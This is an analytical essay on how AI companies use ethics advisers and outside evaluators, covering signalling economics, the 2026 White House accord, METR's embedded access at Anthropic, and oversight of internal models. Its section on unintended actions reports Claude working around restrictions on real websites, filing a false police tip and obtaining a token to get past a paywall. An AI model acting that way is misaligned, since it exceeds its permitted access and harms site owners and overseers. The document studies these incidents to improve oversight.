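| Test | OpenAI's well-being council | Axon's ethics board | DeepMind's AlphaFold experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before the decision | No; OpenAI had said it would go ahead | Yes on a drone pilot; no on drones in schools | Yes |
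| Defined question | Not public | Yes, whether to run the pilot | Partly; the topics are public, the exact questions are not |
| Evidence supplied | Not public, beyond a progress briefing | Incomplete; technical questions remained open | Not public |
| Written reply | None published | No known reply to the vote against the pilot | No separate reply known; DeepMind published its own account |
| Free to publish | Not public; a newspaper revealed the objection | Members published their reasons on resigning | Not public |
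| Costly change | None shown; OpenAI had other reasons to shelve the feature | Probably; no facial recognition on body cameras | None shown; keeping uncertain predictions cost little |

Counting the tests a company passes would be misleading. Axon's board did fairly well on them and had influenced the company on facial recognition, but the company later went around it. A company may also fail the test of giving up something it values simply because its advisers never asked it to, as with AlphaFold.

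The companies could fill many of the gaps. OpenAI could publish the question it asked its council, the date it asked and a one-page reply. Until it does, outsiders have no proof of ethics-washing, but they have little reason to credit the company for the consultation.

Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking a company's ethical commitments seriously. Several overlap with these tests, such as early engagement with the people affected and openness about why the company made a decision. But the tests don't cover two of Wagner's other requirements, that ethics not replace legal rights and that a company state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. An advisory body could pass all six tests while the company's lobbyists cited it as a reason not to legislate. One way to check for this is to read what the company tells legislators about its advisers.

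OpenAI came close to ethics-washing on adult mode, because it kept mentioning the council in public without disclosing the disagreement. But it had never claimed that the council approved of the feature. The charge is much weaker for the parental controls, where OpenAI claimed only that the members had made a modest contribution.

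## Reputation as an incentive for companies and advisers

A company that announces an ethics panel usually hopes that people will trust it more. But if a careless company would have made the same announcement, it does not help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one.

### When appointing advisers tells outsiders something

The economist Michael Spence worked out the underlying idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns employers who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be. Suppose employers pay 2 to people they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else. The time and effort of getting a degree are equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for a productive person and 1.5 for a less productive one. The degree raises either person's pay by 1, so only the productive person gets one. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of productivity, even if the university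 taught nothing useful. Economists call such an action a signal. It is informative because people without the desired quality would lose more than they gained by taking it.

For the same reason, appointing advisers who may object in public can signal that a company is careful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company gains trust worth 20 from having a panel, and that a public objection does it 50 worth of harm. A careful company expects an objection 10% of the time and a careless one 50%. The table also shows what happens if objections stay confidential and do only 10 worth of harm, for instance by making staff unhappy.

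| Company | Average gain if objections are public | Average gain if objections are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 − 10% × 50 = 15 | 20 − 10% × 10 = 19 |
| Careless | 20 − 50% × 50 = −5 | 20 − 50% × 10 = 15 |

Outsiders can conclude that a company with an advisory panel is careful if the advisers' objections are public, because then only the careful company gains by appointing a panel. If objections are confidential, the less careful company gains too, so both appoint panels and outsiders cannot use them to tell the companies apart.

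Outsiders may eventually notice this and trust panels less. But even if that trust were worth only 10, the careful company would still gain 9 from a confidential panel and the careless one 5. A company without a panel might also start to look suspicious. Every company could therefore end up with a panel, and having one would not show outsiders which companies are careful.

Appointing a panel signals that a company is careful only if the loss from a public objection is between 40 and 200. If the loss is below 40, the careless company appoints a panel too, and if it is above 200, even the careful company is better off without one. Journalists and campaigners who treat every objection as a scandal could therefore discourage the companies most willing to hear objections from appointing panels.

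### Three assumptions behind the signal

The example assumes that outsiders learn of every objection. Suppose instead that the company loses 50 when an objection leaks and 10 when it stays private. The careless company then gains from having a panel unless more than three quarters of objections become public. OpenAI's well-being council could not be relied on to make that many public, since the public learned of its objection to adult mode from a newspaper.

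The argument also assumes that companies do not choose compliant advisers. A panel becomes worthwhile for the careless company once it lowers its chance of an objection from 50% to just under 40%. It could do this by picking a few agreeable members or asking easier questions, even if every adviser is honest, and neither would be obvious to outsiders. The signal is stronger when someone other than the company chooses the members and the members can raise subjects of their own.

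Finally, customers, investors or regulators have to care what the advisers think. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, from September 2026, describes growing public resistance to data centres and growing mistrust after a summer of AI security incidents. That probably makes reassurance more valuable to developers. But people who mistrust AI in general may never hear what a particular panel thought of a particular feature. If they hear only that the panel was appointed, the company keeps most of the reputational benefit even when the panel objects.

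Even when all three assumptions hold, the number of objections is an imperfect measure of how careful a company is. A careful company that builds a chatbot for people in mental distress may hear more objections than a careless one that builds a tool for formatting spreadsheets. Comparisons make more sense between companies with similar products.

### How investors react when directors resign

Research on whether public objections harm companies has mainly studied objections by company directors. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, searched American news reports from 1990 to 2003 for resignations by outside directors, meaning directors who were not employees and had no obvious business ties to the company. Their final sample had 52 announcements. In 26 of these, the directors said they were too busy or gave health or family reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26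 as conflicts. Most of these directors complained of uncooperative management or left amid an investigation, poor results or a sale of their shares, but the group also includes directors who gave no reason.

After the conflict announcements, share prices fell by an average of 1.17% in one day and 3.10% over three days, adjusted for movements in the wider market. For a company worth $10 billion, a 3.10% fall is a loss of $310 million. Resignations by busy directors had no clear effect on prices in the same sample.

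Over the next six months, the companies in the conflict group did better than the market and replaced their managers more often. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pressed weak boards to act. That is plausible, but companies in trouble often replace managers anyway, and the sample is small.

The result may also overstate how much an ethical objection would hurt a company. Many of the directors who left in conflict were finance professionals at companies with falling sales and signs of manipulated earnings, so investors had reason to fear for their money. Investors might care much less about an adviser who objects that a profitable chatbot makes people lonely, unless they expect the objection to lead to lawsuits or new rules. But the investors who opposed adult mode were worried about OpenAI's reputation, so they could have taken such an objection seriously.

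Investors also react to unexplained departures. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, found that share prices fell when independent directors left unexpectedly. The companies then performed worse and were more likely to correct their published accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. To find out whether losing the director caused these problems, the researchers looked at directors who had died, since those deaths were unrelated to the company's prospects. If the loss itself did the damage, similar problems should follow a death. Gocek (2017), in a digest for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, explains that the evidence better fitted the view that directors leave because they see trouble coming.

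An unexplained departure from an ethics panel could also be a warning, but only if outsiders notice it. OpenAI did not announce the two departures from its well-being council, though at least one of the members left to take a job at OpenAI, so that departure was almost certainly not a protest.

Directors very rarely resign in open protest. Since 2004, American rules have required listed companies to disclose within days whether a director resigned over a disagreement. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov reviewed more than 54,000 filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. The companies attributed only 4 of 3,825 resignations (about 0.1%) to a disagreement. In these cases, the conflict had usually become public already, so investors learned little from the disclosure.

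Most of the other resignations may have been routine, but some were not. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company mentioned no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to its spending on virtual worlds.

Ethics advisers have no comparable disclosure rule, and some have signed non-disclosure agreements, so their silence is weak evidence that they are satisfied with the company's conduct.

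### What advisers stand to gain and lose

Advisers have reputations too, and the effect on their advice depends on whose opinion they value. A seat on a panel can bring prestige, early access to models, data for research and invitations from other companies. An adviser who wants more of these has a reason to be agreeable. Dewally and Peck point out that directors may care more about being known as cooperative than as watchdogs. According to Eckstein and Granov, other companies tend to regard directors who resign in protest as "troublemakers" and avoid appointing them.

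The trade press gives directors similar advice. In March 2020 Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, left Boeing's board because she opposed its request for government aid, and her reasons became public. Corporate Board Member's *When Resigning, Keep Board Discord Confidental* treated the episode as a reminder that public disagreement has consequences. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an ethicist who hopes for more consulting work has even fewer possible clients than a director has possible boards. A professor whose colleagues admire plain speaking, though, may gain by objecting.

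But fear of lending their names to something harmful also gives advisers a reason to speak out. In Dewally and Peck's sample, the directors who left in conflict were typically in their mid-fifties, still working, and on the committees that dealt with accounts or executive pay. Those who left without an announcement were about 65 and retiring. The directors who protested had more of their careers ahead of them and expertise close to the problem, so staying silent could have damaged them most. A child psychologist who advises on a chatbot for teenagers is in a similar position. If the chatbot harms its users, people will ask why she did not prevent it, while an economist on the same panel might escape blame. Specialists in the harm at issue are therefore worth appointing for their stake in preventing it as well as for their knowledge.

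But an adviser who mainly wants to protect her reputation may leave when she could do the most good. *The dark side of outside directors*, an earlier version of the study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, argues that outside directors have an incentive to quit before bad news comes out, both to protect their reputation and to avoid the extra work. Concern for reputation is also a poor protection against hidden harm, because nobody will blame the advisers who approved a feature if users never find out that it hurt them.

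### Staying to influence or leaving to warn

Advisers who lose an argument can keep arguing inside the company or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a company or other organisation gets worse. People who use voice can explain exactly what is wrong, but they are easy to ignore. Exit is harder to ignore, but the organisation may not learn why people left, as when a customer stops buying. Complaints have more force when the people making them could leave. However, if leaving is too easy, those who care most leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps some of them arguing for longer.

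A public resignation combines exit with voice. It is also evidence of how strongly someone objects, because a director who gives up pay and position over a disagreement probably takes it seriously. An ethics adviser who leaves an unpaid panel that meets twice a year gives up much less, so her departure is weaker evidence unless she explains it, and her contract may forbid that.

Whether she should stay depends on how much influence she will have later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch would do 100 units of harm, and that her public resignation has a 20% chance of stopping it. Leaving prevents 20 units on average. If she stays, this launch goes ahead, but she will advise on five later products that would each do 50 units of harm, and she expects to reduce that harm by 10%. Staying then prevents 25 units, so it is the better choice. If she can reduce the later harm by only 5%,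 staying prevents 12.5 units and she should leave.

Advisers who enjoy their position have a reason to choose the more flattering estimate of their influence. They can check that estimate by asking what the company has changed on their advice that it did not already want to change. Hirschman described another danger in the case of officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War. They stayed on as recognised dissenters, which eased their consciences, but their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it.

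A threat to resign can get more attention than another objection, but it usually works only once. If the company refuses and the adviser leaves, she can't make the threat again. If it refuses and she stays, executives have no reason to believe her next threat. If the company gives in, she could threaten again, but it now knows that keeping her requires concessions. It can let her term run out or stop asking her about difficult products.

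The threat of resignation also depends on publicity, since a company loses little when an adviser leaves unnoticed. Advisers can strengthen the threat by resigning together, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did, because nine resignations are harder to dismiss as a personal grievance than one.

Advisers who are free to publish can warn the public without resigning, and can keep advising if the company lets them. Resignation is most necessary when confidentiality prevents advisers from speaking out in any other way, but that may also be when it exposes them to the most legal risk.

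### Does a reputational motive discredit the arrangement?

Critics of ethics panels often assume that a company that consults outsiders to improve its image cannot be serious. They are partly right. Such a company will concentrate on products that journalists write about and may lose interest when the coverage stops. It will also prefer the cheapest panel that earns trust. If a famous philosopher who attends two meetings improves its image as much as a well-staffed panel would, it has no reputational reason to pay for the panel.

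On the other hand, the signalling example does not require good motives. The careful company appoints advisers because it gains 15, and outsiders still learn something true about it. Concern for reputation can also make a company take account of harm to other people. In the earlier launch example, a public warning could stop a release that a private one could not.

A company's good intentions can disappear when its chief executive leaves or money runs short. A reputation that customers pay for gives even an indifferent successor a reason to keep consulting ethics advisers. Wanting that reputation therefore discredits an advisory arrangement much less than secrecy does. The reputation has to depend on what the company did with the advice, which is possible only if outsiders can find out.

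Anthropic is the hardest case because it sells itself on safety. Yoshino and Lemos write that the company has worked to set itself apart as the "ethical" option in the market, and they credit it with doing more than many competitors to make itself accountable. A developer with this image has more to lose from a scandal, because its customers may have chosen it for its ethics. It therefore has more reason to listen to a warning.

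The same image also gives such a company more reason to hide disagreement. Suppose trust and public objections both matter three times as much to it, so that it gains 60 from a panel's approval and loses 150 from a public objection. If it still loses 10 from a confidential objection, keeping the objection secret avoids a loss of 140, compared with 40 for the company in the first example. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has suppressed an adviser's objection. But outsiders depend heavily on its own account, because it has non-disclosure agreements with advisers and the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust is unpublished.

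A company with a safety brand still faces ordinary commercial pressure. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. He argues that companies will redirect money towards safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. Anthropic's brand may raise the return on safety, especially on safety work that customers can see. People should therefore scrutinise its claims about itself as they would any seller's, and give it credit for disclosures that hurt sales.

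### The White House accord and the moving baseline

Having outside checks may soon no longer set one frontier developer apart from another, because a signal loses its value when everyone sends it. When all job applicants have degrees, employers start to look at which university each one attended. People judging frontier developers may similarly start to look at which outside checks each one has.

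On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and for staff with enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems. It also calls for outside assessments and an independent committee of each company's board to review the results.

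The companies gave up little by signing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Martin observes that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. He would have struck those words from the agreements he used to negotiate, because nobody can show that a company has broken them. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign. Since a careless company could have signed as easily as a careful one, whether a company signed is little evidence of its safety.

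The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the signatories agreed on dates with the administration. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

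The dates still have some value because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, and a signatory without one will have to explain why. But if all six meet the deadline, having an auditor will no longer distinguish them. People will have to compare whom each company hired, what the auditor may examine and whether the public will see the report.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and limit it to a few easy questions, another could give a stricter firm full access, and both would have kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from tighter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Wheeler (2026),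 in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies may define the scope of their own oversight.

The gap already existed in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, gave President Joe Biden's administration voluntary commitments. Some of these called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology. Three years later, the companies now have a deadline for hiring someone but still no agreed standard for whom to hire. Under the old system in Gujarat, every plant had an audit, but the audits missed most of the pollution.

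The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary measures need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. In the signalling example, enforcement would penalise carelessness whether or not customers noticed it. Hiring an auditor would then reveal less about a company, since even reluctant companies would have to do it. This would be worthwhile if the audits were rigorous, because the public benefits more from every developer meeting a decent standard than from knowing which ones volunteered.

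The auditors will not replace ethics advisers, because none of the accord's commitments requires a company to ask anyone whether, for example, a chatbot should encourage a lonely user to keep talking. A developer that wants to show it is more careful than the other signatories could therefore let outside advisers choose some of their subjects and publish their conclusions, which a careless competitor would find hard to copy.

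## Advice on models used only inside the company

A company's concern for its reputation protects the public only when outsiders can see what the company does, and they see very little of the models that developers use only internally. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An adviser whom Anthropic consulted only about launches would have had no reason to hear of Model 2.

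### Why internal use raises ethical questions of its own

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough. Developers now rely heavily on their own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems.

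Using internal models for AI research speeds up the development of the next model. Faster progress may bring new medicines sooner, but it also gives legislators, schools and other companies less time to prepare, and none of them has a say in the pace.

Internal use can also concentrate power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and can run them with vastly more computing power. A company could use that lead to outmanoeuvre competitors or plan a lobbying campaign. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has abused its lead in this way, but the executives deciding whether to allow such a use would also benefit from it.

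The safeguards may be weaker inside the company, too. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations between contractors and its models. Contractors are easier to identify and dismiss than anonymous customers, which might justify somewhat looser rules, but a company should have to justify those rules to someone.

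### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

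In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of another case, which Axios reported. While working on an internal statistics project, Claude, without being asked, requested an access token and got past a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia. Anthropic said Claude took only totals and did not access any voter registration system.

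Haiku 4.5 had been available to the public since the previous autumn, so the secrecy that mattered in Philadelphia was about how Anthropic used it. The police did not know about Anthropic's work and had not agreed to take part. University researchers who want to experiment on people usually have to take their plan to an ethics committee, which asks who could be hurt, whether they have consented and who will tell them if something goes wrong. An outside adviser could have asked Anthropic the same questions before it connected its evaluations to the live internet. Without knowing much about machine learning, the adviser might have suggested testing on copies of websites and notifying the owner of a real one within days.

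### The pressures that are missing

When only a company's own staff use a model, there are no customers to leave and journalists can't try it. Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT for Teens only because OpenAI had released it, and critics could object to adult mode only because Altman had announced it. If an internal model damages someone else's system, the owner may notice the damage but not know whose model caused it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself took a week to work out whose model was responsible.

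Employees know about internal use, but they depend on the company for their pay and often own its shares. Investors learn only what the company tells them or what leaks.

In the signalling example, a careless company avoids appointing outspoken advisers because it fears a public objection. When nobody else can see the model, it has reason to fear one only if the advisers may publish. An adviser on internal use therefore needs better terms than an adviser on a product. She needs access to records and staff because she can't test the model by buying a subscription. She also needs the right to report what she learns because probably nobody else will report it.

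### METR's access to Anthropic

The closest precedent for such terms comes from evaluation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It explained that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators see that information and publish evidence and conclusions based on it.

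Under the terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls within one.

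The company has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But METR is there by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot send them away.

Still, the terms are better than before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it, even if the veto is never used.

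Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment that followed. It gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could afford to work unpaid because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic can still withdraw access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

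Other evaluators will have different finances. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would lose more than METR would if customers became afraid of the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

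### What METR found, and what Anthropic redacted

On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

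Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

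METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, that implies Anthropic would have been working at roughly 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. In informal polls, staff put the effect on their own work far higher, at about 12 times on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion as confidently. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The internal models' scores made that argument much harder to defend.

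But the public can check only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the fixed categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

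According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. Anthropic has a commercial interest in withholding information that would speed up a rival, but readers would need the same information to judge whether Anthropic is moving too fast, and the company weighed these interests by itself.

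Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That study concerned the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, a topic that probably involves fewer trade secrets than ways to speed up research.

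Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. An ethics adviser would have wanted that information too, because it would help show whether the company's use of computing matches its stated priorities.

### METR's criticism of the risk reports

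In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. A staff survey was too small and too coarsely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

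In the public version of the August report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

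The public wording was defensible, but "less than two" and "roughly two" give quite different impressions, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

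Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the November assessment that Anthropic had passed the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's publications may have influenced the announcement, which came five days later. But Anthropic gave different grounds, and a company preparing to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose such things.

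Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

### Where measurement ends and ethical advice begins

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. It can report that research has roughly doubled in speed, but this does not settle whether Anthropic should continue at that speed. Two people could accept every figure in the assessment and still disagree, because one cares more about getting new medicines a year earlier and the other about the chance of losing control of the technology.

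The boundary between estimating a risk and making a moral judgement about it is not always clear. Calling a risk "low" combines an estimate of its likelihood with a view of how much risk people should tolerate. A 1% chance that a product ships late is low, but hardly anyone would say the same of a 1% chance of catastrophe. An evaluator who uses the word has made a moral judgement, though perhaps one that most readers share.

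A company must also decide how sure it needs to be that a threshold has been crossed before it acts. Suppose it has promised stronger precautions once AI doubles the speed of its research, and its best estimate of the speedup is 1.97 times, with a wide margin of error. It could act when the estimate reaches two, or as soon as two is plausible. An evaluator such as METR can narrow the margin of error, but the choice depends on whether acting too early would be worse than acting too late. An ethics adviser could help the company judge that, preferably before anyone knows the estimate.

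The redactions also raised the ethical question of whether keeping information from rivals justified keeping it from everyone. METR could describe how the redactions affected its report but had no power to settle that question, and Anthropic has not said that it consulted anyone else.

### Apollo Research's proposals

In April 2025, before most of these events, Apollo Research published the most detailed plan for overseeing internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). It describes two dangers. A model whose aims differ from its developer's could help build its successors and pass its own aims on to them, until people lose control. Or a company could gain so much from models nobody else has that it acquires unchecked economic or political power without the public or the government noticing.

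They propose several layers of protection:

- Developers would extend their safety policies to internal use, with tests and safeguards in place before staff start using a model.
- A written usage policy would set out which people and which AI systems may use the model, and for what.
- A dedicated team would check that staff follow the policy, and an oversight board would supervise the whole arrangement.
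- The company would give selected information about its internal models to selected outsiders, especially in government.
- Companies and governments would plan together for emergencies.

Ethical advice fits naturally into the usage policy, because somebody has to decide which uses to forbid. A policy that specified when staff may connect a model to other people's systems would also have helped with Claude's behaviour on real websites.

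The oversight board is the plan's weak point. If the company appoints the board's members and can overrule them, the board will have the same problems as other internal boards, and outsiders will be even less likely to notice. The plan addresses this partly by requiring disclosure to outsiders. Disclosing only to the government would protect trade secrets, but it would do little about the second danger if officials also wanted the company to stay ahead, for instance because they wanted its models for military use.

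### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, a statute that took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both deal with internal use, though to different degrees. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What to report about internal use | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | How the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
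| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | When the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

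SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The requirement covers models that a company never releases. But the risk summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so an outside adviser cannot read them unless the company shows them to her.

The EU's rules mostly apply once a developer puts a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble says that its duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue either way about whether this exempts a model that writes the code for its products. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also cover frontier developers, and METR has published a guide for laboratory staff that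 covers these rules.

Quarterly reporting may be too slow for companies whose research is accelerating. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from four months to nine.

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, so the false tip in Philadelphia would probably not qualify. Neither law requires a company to ask anyone outside it whether it should use a model in a particular way.

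### What a company could ask an ethics adviser

A company does not need outside advice on every internal task, but it could ask an adviser to help sort uses into those that staff may start freely, those that need a review and those that it rules out. Writing code in an isolated environment would usually belong in the first group. Testing on live websites, or letting a model train its successor with little human oversight, would need a review. The company might rule out using an unreleased model to study how to influence particular legislators, and executives should not judge that kind of use alone.

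The company could also ask its advisers who must be told about an internal model or its actions. The owner of a website that a model has interfered with has the strongest claim, and should be told within days even if the damage is slight. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust should be told about a model far more capable than any on sale without having to ask. It is harder to decide whether the public should know that such a model exists. Announcing it might make competitors hurry, but keeping it secret would prevent people from preparing for it or objecting to it.

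The hardest question is when to stop, and the company should settle it in advance, because a team halfway through a successful project will find reasons to finish it. For example, the company could agree that if a model acts on someone else's system outside its task, staff will pause all similar uses until a person from another team has reviewed the case. The adviser could help choose what triggers a pause and later report whether the company followed the rule.

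### Secrecy, security and speed

Companies have serious reasons to keep outsiders away from internal models. If every competitor learned from a published report how to double the speed of its research, the report could do far more harm than the secrecy it ended.

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside investigators should still publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents. Independent scientists gain less than employees do from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Readers who can see the evidence can also judge the investigators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepted that some redaction is unavoidable.

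The objection about secrecy applies less to ethics advisers than to METR, because the advisers' reports would need fewer technical details. An adviser could publish the kinds of use a company allows, the number of times a model went beyond its task and how long the company took to tell those affected, without explaining how to train a model. If the company and the adviser disagree about a redaction, a third person with access to the full text could decide. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information.

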